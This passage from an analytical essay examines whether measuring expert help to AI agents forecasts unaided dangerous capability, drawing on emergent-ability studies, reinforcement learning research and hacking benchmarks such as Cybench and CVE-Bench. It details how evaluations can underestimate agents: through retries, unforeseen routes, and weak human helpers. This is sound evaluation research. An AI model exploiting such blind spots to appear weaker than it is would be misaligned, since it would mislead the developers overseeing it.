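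### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

The table of equal steps resembles an argument from an older debate about emergent abilities. Researchers had reported abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric.

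"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows that if a model gets each digit or word of an answer right with probability p, it gets all L of them right with probability of about pᴸ and makes about L × (1 − p) mistakes. When the GPT-3 family was tested on adding four-digit numbers, the share of fully correct answers seemed to jump as models grew, while the number of mistakes fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models were better than chance at getting whole answers right, which earlier tests had been too small to detect. In a large collection of benchmarks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics that give no partial credit.

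This supports the early-warning claim, because interventions on the twelve-step attack play the same role as mistakes in a sum. But Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the errors aren't really independent, and said their paper doesn't rule out real emergent abilities.

Some replies accept the arithmetic but question the conclusion drawn from it. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on a computer science blog, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. As the athlete's jump height grows smoothly, the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Clearing the hurdle is what matters for tasks in which many steps in a row must succeed. The smooth measure may also be unavailable in advance, since people may not know how to divide a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it.

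Forecasters want a smooth measure so that they can predict the sharp one, so the first point is not an objection to measuring help. The second is more serious. An expert can help without having a full list of steps beforehand, but must be able to recognise which action makes progress. Experts can do this for an attack that people already know how to carry out, but there may be no expert who can help with a new kind of attack, and then the needed help can't be measured.

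Other replies found sudden change even with metrics that give partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve sets of questions, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues found the same threshold when they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which can change by any amount.

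Past the threshold, performance climbed gradually. An evaluator tracking how much help the agent needs on a task like this might therefore see no change at first, then a steady decline. The initial lack of change would not be evidence of safety, but the decline could still come early enough to serve as a warning if the agent had to improve a good deal more before it could finish alone.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists further tasks on which scores with partial credit rose sharply, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. The translation result is weaker evidence than it seems because it used BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference version. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU is itself a sharp metric. A translation with no matching four-word sequence can score zero even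 if every shorter sequence matches.

The most worrying result for a forecaster is that whether a model gains a capability can depend on chance in training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the data. They tested the models on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one.

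They found a similar split after partly resetting a small language model and retraining it 80 times. With one mixture of training data, some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format and others scored near zero. A model three times the size learned to do this reliably.

A developer usually trains a leading model once. If each new model has a slightly better chance of learning the hard step, the developer will see a series of failures and then a sudden success, even though the chance rose smoothly. Seeing the smooth rise would take many training runs that nobody will pay for. These experiments used small models, so they don't show how often this happens with leading agents, but they make the jump from 1% to 90% plausible. They also give a reason not to infer from a smooth average that performance on each question improves smoothly. A jump on any one question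 would barely have affected the steady curves that van Adrichem and colleagues found for hints.

Measuring help therefore addresses one cause of sudden success, the requirement to get every step right in the same run. A sudden improvement at a single step will still look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, recommends checking whether a claimed jump remains when the metric, prompt or subset of the data changes. The same checks are useful for a claimed gradual decline in help. If help falls smoothly overall but not at all at one step, the overall trend is a poor basis for predicting unaided success.

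### Many attempts instead of one

So far the agent has had one attempt, but a real attacker, or an agent acting on its own, may have thousands. The agent that completes each of the twelve steps with probability 0.70 succeeds in 1.4% of runs, but it has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent runs. Even the agent that completes the hard step 1% of the time and the other eleven 97% of the time has an even chance after about 97 runs.

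It matters even more whether a failure erases the agent's progress. If the first of these agents has to start over after every failed step, it will attempt about 238 steps, on average, before it finishes. If it keeps its progress and repeats only the failed step, it will need about 17. An expert recorded 3.6 interventions per run for this same agent, and each one replaced a step that the agent would usually have completed on its second or third try.

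Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out how much this affects what an evaluator can conclude from failures. They start with a test in which the evaluator divides a task into k milestones and places the agent in a prepared state at the start of each one, and the agent fails every time. They call this record a clean sheet. They then ask how likely the agent is to complete the whole task in a campaign of B attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone.

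If the agent passes each milestone with the same small probability p, two simple approximations give its chance of completing the task.

- If a failure erases all progress, the chance is about Bpᵏ. The agent needs k successes in a row, there are about B places where such a sequence could start, and each has probability pᵏ.
- If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!. The k successes can now fall anywhere among the B attempts, and there are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose their places.

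Both approximations require a small p, a large B and a small resulting chance; the second also requires a small Bp. With four milestones, p = 0.001 and B = 100 attempts, the first gives a chance of one in 10 billion and the second about one in 240,000. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first chance and multiplies the second by 16.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this reasoning to a real case in which every run failed. Google DeepMind had tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a task called "Implement paper", which had four milestones, and each model failed all ten runs at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent with this record could make before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%. The answer is 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If failures erase all progress, the answer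 is at least 169 by hand calculation and 185 by a more exact computer-assisted proof.

An agent with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone would still fail all forty tests 2.5% of the time, so forty failures can't rule it out at this confidence level. Its chance of passing four milestones in a row is about 0.00006. In 169 attempts, such a run could start at 166 places, so the chance of at least one run is at most 166 × 0.00006, or just under 1%. An agent that keeps its progress only needs four successes anywhere among its attempts. Its chance of getting them is about 0.8% in ten attempts and just above 1% in eleven.

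More testing helps far less when the agent keeps its progress after a failure. The table shows for how many attempts the evaluator can still certify a risk of at most 1%. For the case where failures erase progress, it uses the paper's calculation.

| Milestones | Failed tests at each | Attempts if failures erase progress | Attempts if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
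| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

In the rows with four milestones, if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the evaluator can certify only about as many attempts as there were failed tests at each milestone. To certify a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts with four milestones, the evaluator would need about 1,200 failed tests in total if failures erase progress and about 16 million if they don't.

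Many real tasks lie between the two extremes. A stolen password may still work after a later step fails, but a defender who notices the failure may reset the password. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cover such cases by dividing the task into segments, so that a failure erases only the progress made in the current segment. An evaluator therefore has to measure the consequences of failures as well as how often they occur.

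All these numbers depend on the agent being at least as likely to pass a milestone from a prepared state as from any state it reaches by itself, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. The test doesn't check this assumption, which fails if the agent's own work leaves it better placed than the evaluator's version does, or if it learns from earlier attempts. The numbers also depend on there being no way around a milestone. If an agent finds one, even the limit of ten attempts may be too high.

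The assumption can also fail when attempts share a hidden cause. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, an agent has whatever it needs in 1% of campaigns and passes both milestones, and in the rest it passes neither. Separate tests would find a 1% success rate for each milestone, and multiplying them would suggest that one campaign in 10,000 succeeds, when one in 100 actually does. Repeated runs in METR's data agree strongly, which is a reason to take this problem seriously. A shared cause can also lead to overestimates of success over repeated attempts, because an agent that lacks something essential may fail the fiftieth attempt for the same reason as the first.

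An agent may also become less capable after a failure. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made, and larger models had the same problem. An expert who replaces each failed step with a correct one removes this handicap, so an assisted run could overstate how well the agent would continue alone. However, models that reasoned at length before answering didn't have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The problem is therefore probably minor for current agents, which generally reason this way.

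The help an agent needs in one run can thus overstate how far it is from succeeding over many runs. An evaluator can reduce this error by letting the agent retry a failed step several times before the expert intervenes. With five tries per step, the agent that completes each step with probability 0.70 needs an average of 0.03 interventions instead of 3.6. A step that it completes 1% of the time still requires help in 95% of runs. The help that remains after retries is therefore mostly for steps the agent can rarely complete on its own.

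Retrying works only if the agent notices that it has failed and the failure does no lasting damage. The phishing agent never discovered that it had the wrong person, so it had no reason to repeat its research, and a few wrong passwords may lock an account for good. But where an agent can retry easily and keep its progress, it may complete the task alone while a count based on single attempts still shows three or four interventions. A developer relying on that count would have no lead time.

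## Will later models supply what the expert supplies now?

A decline in how much expert help models need is a warning of unaided success only if later models learn to do what the expert still does. How likely that is depends on the kind of help. A model can probably learn to choose well among actions it already proposes, but training can't give it access to a locked laboratory.

### When the expert only chooses

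In expert best-of-N, the model proposes N actions and the expert chooses one. If the model produces an action with probability p, the chance that this action appears among N independent proposals is at most N × p. The expert can only pick from those proposals, so selection makes any action at most N times as likely. Each choice therefore adds at most log₂(N) bits, which is about 3.3 bits for ten proposals and 4 for sixteen.

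The average effect is smaller. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that always taking the best of n answers shifts a model's distribution of answers by at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n in natural-log units, which is about 2.6 bits for sixteen answers. DeepMind's formula can greatly overstate what a choice supplies. An expert who takes the last of sixteen actions adds 8.1 bits to the score, about twice the 4-bit maximum for a choice among sixteen.

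An expert's small choices can still greatly affect whether a run succeeds. Suppose an agent proposes a good action 30% of the time at each of twelve steps. Working alone, it completes all twelve about once in 1.9 million runs. With sixteen proposals at each step and an expert who always recognises a good one, it completes 96% of runs. The expert supplies about 21 bits of selection, while the agent supplies all the ideas.

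Success under selection is therefore weak evidence of what the agent can do alone today. Its value as a warning depends on whether training can make good proposals more common. If their share rose from 30% to 95%, the agent would complete the attack alone 54% of the time.

Researchers study the same gap on ordinary questions by comparing how often a model succeeds in one try with how often it succeeds at least once in k tries. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for a small mathematics model. On one set of problems, the model was right in 24.4% of single tries, but it solved 80.9% of the problems at least once in 256 tries. On a set of competition problems, the figures were 7.4%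 and 53.3%.

### What training does with occasional success

Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker does much the same job during training as an expert who selects among a model's answers. The model samples several answers to each problem, a program marks which are right, and training makes those answers more likely. If this works, the model no longer needs anyone to pick out its good answers.

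In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more frequent and adds no new ones. They compared base models with the same models after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. To check that the base models weren't just guessing, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions. On one benchmark, a base model had solved 25 such questions, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning.

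This conclusion supports the early-warning claim. If training mainly turns occasional success into regular success, an agent's performance with a selecting expert is a reasonable guide to what a trained successor could do alone.

An untrained model's score over many tries is a rough guide to what it could do in one try after training, because training closes only part of the gap between the two. Across six training algorithms, Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's score in one try stayed more than 40 points below the untrained model's score in 256 tries. Chen and colleagues similarly found that a common algorithm raised success in one try on a set of olympiad problems from 28.5% to 39.6%, while the untrained model solved 78.5% of the problems at least once in 256 tries.

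Where training does close the gap, it can do so quickly. The model that Chen and colleagues trained scored an average of 37.3% in one try on two hard tests after five passes through the training problems, and fifteen more passes raised this only to 37.7%. A model that needs an expert to select among its attempts may therefore succeed without one after a single training run, rather than a whole model generation later. This applies most to hacking, where a program can often check whether an attack worked. Training on laboratory work would be slower, because someone has to run each experiment to learn the result.

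The argument by Yue and colleagues would also support a reassuring conclusion, though several replies make it doubtful. On their account, if an expert looks through hundreds of proposals and finds nothing useful, training has no success to reinforce, so the next model should fail too. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or lose what the model already samples.

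Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that untrained models often reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. They used another model to judge the reasoning and counted only sound solutions. By that count, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version at every number of tries up to 1,024.

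Chen and colleagues instead followed the problems that their model had never solved in 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but more of the other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell and hid the gains. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, the trained model solved more problems in 256 tries on difficult tests than the untrained model did.

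A controlled experiment suggests when each side is right. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained very small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The initial training covered problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on these problems made the models more reliable at them, but the models solved no more of them when given 128 tries at each. After reinforcement learning on problems with eleven to fourteen operations, which they could already solve occasionally, the models solved more of those problems in 128 tries. They also solved more problems with fifteen to twenty operations, on which they had scored close to zero.

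A dangerous task that an agent completes only rarely, or only when the expert selects among its proposals, may be like the problems with eleven to fourteen operations. If so, training on that task could teach the agent to do harder tasks for which the expert had found no good proposals.

### Agents that learn to recover

These experiments used single questions, while agents act over many steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a search agent on questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 tries per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 test questions and the untrained one 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the untrained one missed and missed one that the untrained one solved, a difference too small to rule out chance.

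*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. On four interactive tests, including programming and database queries, trained agents stayed ahead of untrained ones as the number of tries increased.

Those agents improved mainly by learning to recover from errors, which is a problem for anyone measuring help. The researchers put trained and untrained agents in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained agent chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a grid game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After such a mistake, the trained agent finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the untrained one.

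If an expert picks a good action at every step, the agent never has to recover from a mistake. A newer model that recovers better might then score about the same in expert bits as an older one, even if it succeeds alone much more often. This is another reason to let an agent retry before the expert intervenes.

### Combining steps the agent can already do

Many experts not only choose but also tell the agent what to do next, and the agent may carry out each instruction perfectly well. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can replace this kind of help, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit.

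Three small language models learned two operations almost perfectly, but none of them solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, even in 64 tries. Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. The third model's score rose from zero to 47.6%. It had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once beforehand, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

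Qu then gave the models 100 worked examples of mixed problems. The two models that had been stuck now solved 6.4% and 4.6% of the test problems in one try. Reinforcement learning raised these rates to 45.2% and 31.1%.

Other experiments agree that a few complete examples can matter more than a lot of practice.

- *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models to apply four string functions in a row. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%. After a warm-up on worked examples, it reached about 50% on one version of the task and 61% on another, with half the training budget.
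- In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples with two parts learned to solve problems with three to five. Models without those examples did not improve, although they could do each part.
- *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

An earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues, which Qu describes, provides contrary evidence. Models in that experiment learned to combine two functions by reinforcement learning without seeing any examples of the combination. Results from the third model in Qu's own experiment suggest one possible explanation, that a few lucky successes can start this learning.

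An agent that can do every part of an attack may fail to complete the whole attack for several releases, then succeed after a small change in its training data. Human-assisted runs produce the data needed for that change, because each successful run is a complete record of the attack. If a developer trains on those records, the model may no longer need the help that the developer was measuring. Keeping the records out of the training data preserves some lead time, although someone who steals the model could make new ones.

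Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show that a model can learn to solve more problems with little outside help. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 tries. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to those problems, then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved in 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning.

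Copying an expert doesn't always work well. When Zhai and colleagues trained their search agent to imitate 200 expert searches, it solved 73 of the 100 chained questions, fewer than the untrained agent.

### Using training as a forecast

Since training can replace some of an expert's help, the amount of training a model needs may show how close it is to succeeding unaided. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested this idea before most of the work on hints. They took language models that did no better than chance on a task and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on examples of that task. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at an earlier stage of development than models without this training, and using more examples moved that point earlier still.

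Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the few examples that fit in a prompt to estimate when a model would start to succeed without fine-tuning. In some cases, the estimate was accurate for models trained with up to four times as much computing power as any used for the forecast.

The number of training examples here measures how much help a model needs. As with the hints that van Adrichem and colleagues used, this measure changes before the model succeeds unaided. The method forecasts when success begins, but not when it becomes reliable. The researchers tested it on ordinary benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded, so they could check its forecasts. To apply it to a cyberattack, a developer would have to train models on successful attacks, which could create the ability the developer hopes to predict.

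### Help that training may not replace

Some of what an expert provides isn't a skill that a model can learn by practice. Tools or hired people may supply it instead.

METR counts a model's lack of facts as a real limitation only when the facts are specific to the task, because a few lines in every prompt can supply general ones, such as today's date or how the agent's tools work. A search tool or more training may be enough to supply published facts about a task, but reinforcement learning alone probably isn't. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that reinforcement learning carried a model's skills over to a new setting when examples of that setting made up 1% of the model's initial training, but not when they made up 0.1% or none of it.

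Nobody can train a model on a secret such as the layout of a particular company's network. The agent has to discover it, or bribe or deceive someone who knows. An evaluator should therefore let the agent search and explore before the expert tells it anything, and count as the expert's contribution only the facts the agent could not find.

An agent's inability to choose its own goals offers little protection against misuse, because a malicious user can state a goal in one sentence. This inability matters more when an agent acts without a user. Training can teach an agent to choose intermediate goals if a program can check whether they led to success. Judgement about which large goal is worth pursuing is harder to train, because the result may take months to appear and people may disagree about how to score it. Choosing which experiment to run in AI research raises the same difficulty.

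An experienced technician may see that a cell culture looks wrong without being able to explain how. Text contains little of this tacit knowledge, so training models on more text will probably teach them only some of it. Pictures, video and sensor readings could teach more. Laboratory robots could take over routine handling, and a technician or a contract laboratory could do the rest. An agent that can write clear instructions and interpret the results may not need the skill itself.

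When a task requires physical access, somebody has to enter the building or plug in the device. Better reasoning doesn't remove that requirement, but an agent may persuade or pay a person to do it, which METR counts as acting autonomously.

**Credentials.** A model also can't learn a password, a verified account or a licence to buy controlled materials in general, though it can learn to steal or buy one. Agents in ARC Evals' phishing test tried to steal one. The evaluator can supply the credential in the main test, as Kinniment and colleagues did with login details, and test separately whether the agent can get one itself.

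If an evaluator counts all these kinds of help together, the trend can mislead. Suppose an agent planning a laboratory procedure needs nine interventions, three of which are manual work by a technician. Better models may reduce the nine to three but no further. A developer watching the total would see it level off and might conclude that the danger had too. If a contract laboratory then begins to accept orders from agents, the last three interventions disappear without any new model. The developer needs a separate count of the help that training could replace, and a record of what the other kinds cost and who sells them.

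### Routes the expert rejects

An expert can also make an agent look weaker than it is if the agent has a route that nobody foresaw, a possibility that *Declare and Justify* warns about. For example, an agent working alone might break into a test network 40% of the time through a badly configured printer. An expert who has only seen the attack done through the login server might reject every action involving the printer. The agent then needs five interventions to get in through the login server, and the developer wrongly concludes that unaided success is several models away.

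Qu's experiment contains a small example of this error. Some models never practised the second string operation by itself but saw it in 300 mixed problems. They scored close to zero when tested on that operation alone, so an evaluator would have concluded that they lacked an essential skill. But they sometimes used the operation correctly within a complete solution, and reinforcement learning then raised their success on whole problems from less than 1% to between 17% and 40%.

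This objection doesn't undermine the definition of needed help. An agent that can finish alone needs no help, whatever the expert did, so the record from the assisted run is wrong. The evaluator can often catch the mistake by also running the agent unaided. If the agent succeeds alone 40% of the time, ten unaided runs will almost certainly include a success. But a warning would be most useful when success is rare, and if the printer route works only 1% of the time, the evaluator will miss it in ten runs about 90% of the time.

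In a simulated network, the evaluator can also copy the state of the test whenever the expert rejects an action, then let the agent continue from the rejected action in the copy. This takes more runs, but it shows directly whether the expert was right. Without this check, the agent may still be recorded as needing a lot of help after it has begun to succeed alone. The problem will probably grow as agents find more methods that experts don't know.

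### When the helper is no better than the agent

Help can also lose its value because the agent has become better at the task than the person helping it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone. They did better together when the person was stronger alone, and worse when the AI system was. The losses appeared mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, as choosing among an agent's proposals does. The experiments predate current agents, but similar losses probably still occur because people sometimes overrule good suggestions or accept bad ones.

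Two studies by the research institute RAND show how fast the balance between what experts and models supply can change in hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use leading AI models. On the easiest attack, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI access among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds, but the differences were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

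In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to agents built on models available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier study had been allowed eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person intervened only when a process stopped responding. Under METR's standard, such interventions count as maintaining the test, not as helping the agent.

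None of the participants were experts in attacking computer systems, so the comparison doesn't show that expert help has become useless. The later tests also used newer models that acted as agents, whereas people in the first study used chatbots and carried out the attacks themselves. The chatbots refused some requests from half of the participants with AI access. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

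It does show that poor results from people with AI assistance can be a bad predictor of what agents will soon do alone. A developer relying on the first study in January would have seen almost no success on the harder attacks, and agents could complete them by April. The study measured uplift rather than how much help an agent needed, so it isn't a case of the latter failing as a warning. But the same participants would have made poor helpers in a human-assisted run, because they couldn't have completed the harder attacks themselves and might not have recognised a good next step when the agent proposed one. The evaluator would have recorded that even a lot of help was not enough, only months before agents could complete the attacks without any.

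An evaluator can detect this problem by comparing the agent's success with and without help. If the expert clearly improves the agent's results, the amount of help it needs is still informative. If the agent does equally well alone and usually succeeds, it is too late for an early warning. If it usually fails either way, the expert may lack the ability to do the task, so the evaluator should have the expert try it alone before using the result to judge the agent.

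Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target system. If an evaluator doesn't reset the system between runs, the next model can get unrecorded help, and it will then appear on the chart to need less help than it does.

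## The record in hacking tasks

Several of the hacking tests described below compare the same agents with and without a fixed hint, which allows a rough check of the early-warning claim. If assisted runs show what later models will do alone, a later model should reach an earlier model's assisted score without the hint, and the delay between the two results gives some idea of the lead time. A direct check would follow several generations of models on one attack and record how much help each needed until one succeeded alone, but none of these tests does this.

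### Scores with and without a hint

In a capture-the-flag task, an agent finds a secret string, the flag, by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program or cracking a code. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 such tasks from professional-level competitions and ran eight models on them in two ways. In unguided runs, the agent received only the goal and some files. In guided runs, it also had to answer a series of questions, the last of which asked for the flag. The earlier questions, such as which file contained the login details, helped the agent by telling it what to look for.

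This guidance made little difference when agents had one attempt per task. The best score was 17.5% both with and without it. Across the eight models, the average rose only from 9.7% to 10.9%, and three models did worse with guidance. Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three attempts per task in each of four versions of the agent program. The best score was 20% (eight tasks) without guidance and 27.5% (eleven tasks) with it.

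The set-up may explain part of this. An unguided agent had 15 turns to use as it liked, while a guided one had five turns per question and could submit only one answer to each. Guidance therefore put an agent at a disadvantage if it needed ten turns to explore before giving its first answer.

Guidance did help agents solve harder tasks. Without it, agents solved nothing that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With guidance and three attempts, one agent solved a task that had taken people just over two hours. Every model failed the hardest task, which took the fastest team almost 25 hours, even when the questions pointed to the right technique.

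Later models passed the old guided score without guidance. Princeton HAL, a leaderboard for agent tests, lists a best score of 25% in early 2025, from o3-mini. TakeOverBench, a website that relates benchmark scores to scenarios of AI takeover, lists 35% for Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), 38% for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) scored 89% and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) scored 100% on 35 of the 40 tasks, according to an online summary of Anthropic's results, also called *Cybench*.

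The guided runs also gave partial credit, and the score for OpenAI's o1-preview looks in hindsight like an early sign. The model answered an average of 46.8% of the questions per task, more than any other model, but found only 10% of the flags with or without guidance. Princeton HAL later listed it at 20%, the same as a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its partial credit may have reflected ability that the original program did not bring out.

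Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found a much larger effect of help. They gave a GPT-4 agent five attempts at each of 15 known software flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the published description of the flaw, but only one (7%) without it. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none even with the description. Assisted scores can evidently jump too, and GPT-3.5's result would have given a forecaster no warning of GPT-4's.

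Without the description, the agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. The description therefore probably helped the agent with more than identifying the flaw.

Whether such a description counts as help depends on the attack. These descriptions were public, so anyone attacking an unpatched system could read them, and an agent with a search tool could find them itself. For that kind of attack, the 87% success rate with descriptions was already close to the unaided rate in April 2024, which left no time for a warning. The 7% rate without them is the relevant figure for undisclosed flaws, which the attacker has to find first.

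A better program around the same model may partly make up for the lack of a description. In *Teams of LLM agents can exploit zero-day vulnerabilities*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, teams of GPT-4 agents tried to exploit 14 real flaws without descriptions. They exploited up to 42% in five attempts and 18% in one, according to *xOffense* (2025). The flaws were different from the original 15, so this doesn't show how much of the rise from 7% came from the teamwork. But a developer who expects the next jump to come from a new model could easily miss one caused by a new program around an existing model.

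In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They built working copies of 40 web applications with critical flaws and gave agents based on GPT-4o five attempts at each. The paper's results section reports that the best agents exploited 25% of the flaws with a description and 13% without one, but its introduction gives 13% as the score with a description. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists 12.5% with a description and 10% without, which fits the introduction. The description may therefore have helped agents exploit as many as five more flaws or as few as one.

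One of their agent programs, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without the description of the flaw. Zhu and colleagues found from its records that it had sometimes found and exploited an easier flaw than the one described. The description had directed the agent to a harder method, and an expert can do the same by rejecting a method they don't recognise.

OpenAI later used the same test with less help and stricter scoring. The agent received no description or source code, and OpenAI measured success on a single attempt, according to its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). OpenAI could run only 34 of the 40 tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 80% in November 2025, up from 53% for an earlier OpenAI model. Counting the six missing tasks as failures would lower its score to 68%. *CyberEvolver* lists GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, at 90% without a description.

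The table shows how long each assisted score stood before a later model matched it without help, using the earliest suitable score above.

| Test and date of publication | With help | Without help | Later score without help | Lag | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, August 2024 | 27.5% | 20% | Claude Opus 4: 38%, May 2025 | 9 months | Fair: same tasks, but programs and numbers of attempts may differ |
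| CVE-Bench, March 2025 | 25% | 13% | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 80%, November 2025 | At most 8 months | Fair: 34 of 40 tasks, one attempt instead of five |
| GPT-4 on 15 known flaws, April 2024 | 87% | 7% | GPT-5.3-Codex: 90% on CVE-Bench, February 2026 | 22 months | Poor: different flaws |

### What the lags are worth

These lags are approximate and may be too long or too short. The first model known to pass an old assisted score often passed it by a wide margin, so an earlier model may have passed it unnoticed, which would make the true lag shorter. Publication delays have the opposite effect. The CVE-Bench experiments used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, four months before the paper appeared, so a developer testing its own model before release would have had four more months of warning.

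Later models did reach the assisted scores, which is encouraging for the early-warning claim. But hacking scores were rising quickly, so later models would eventually have reached those scores even if performance with hints had no predictive value. Assisted scores are useful as a warning only if they improve on forecasts made from unaided scores alone.

On Cybench, the assisted score added little as a warning, because agents already solved a fifth of the tasks alone and a forecaster could have tracked that figure directly. On CVE-Bench, a developer who used the assisted score of 25% to predict the next generation's performance would have greatly underestimated it. The vulnerability description added at most 12 percentage points, while about eight months of progress in models and agent programs added 67.

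The GPT-4 experiment is the best case for measuring assisted performance. The assisted score showed that the agent could already carry out most of the attacks and mainly needed to be told about the flaw. The unaided score of one flaw in 15 would, on its own, have suggested almost no ability. The assisted result was a useful warning because it identified the one ability that a developer should watch. It didn't show when agents would gain that ability, and the lag of 22 months is too uncertain to use as an estimate because it comes from comparing results on two different sets of flaws.

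Averages also hide the most relevant evidence, which is how agents did on individual tasks. If needing little help means that an agent is close to succeeding, the tasks that an old model solved only with a hint should be among the first that newer models solve alone. Checking whether the three extra tasks in Cybench's best guided result followed this pattern would require results for each task, with and without help, for several models. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes part of such a record for BountyBench, a test based on real flaws reported for cash rewards. Its chart shows which agents succeeded on which items, but the lab doesn't publish what the agents did in each attempt, so outsiders can't judge how close a failed agent came or what help it would have needed to succeed.

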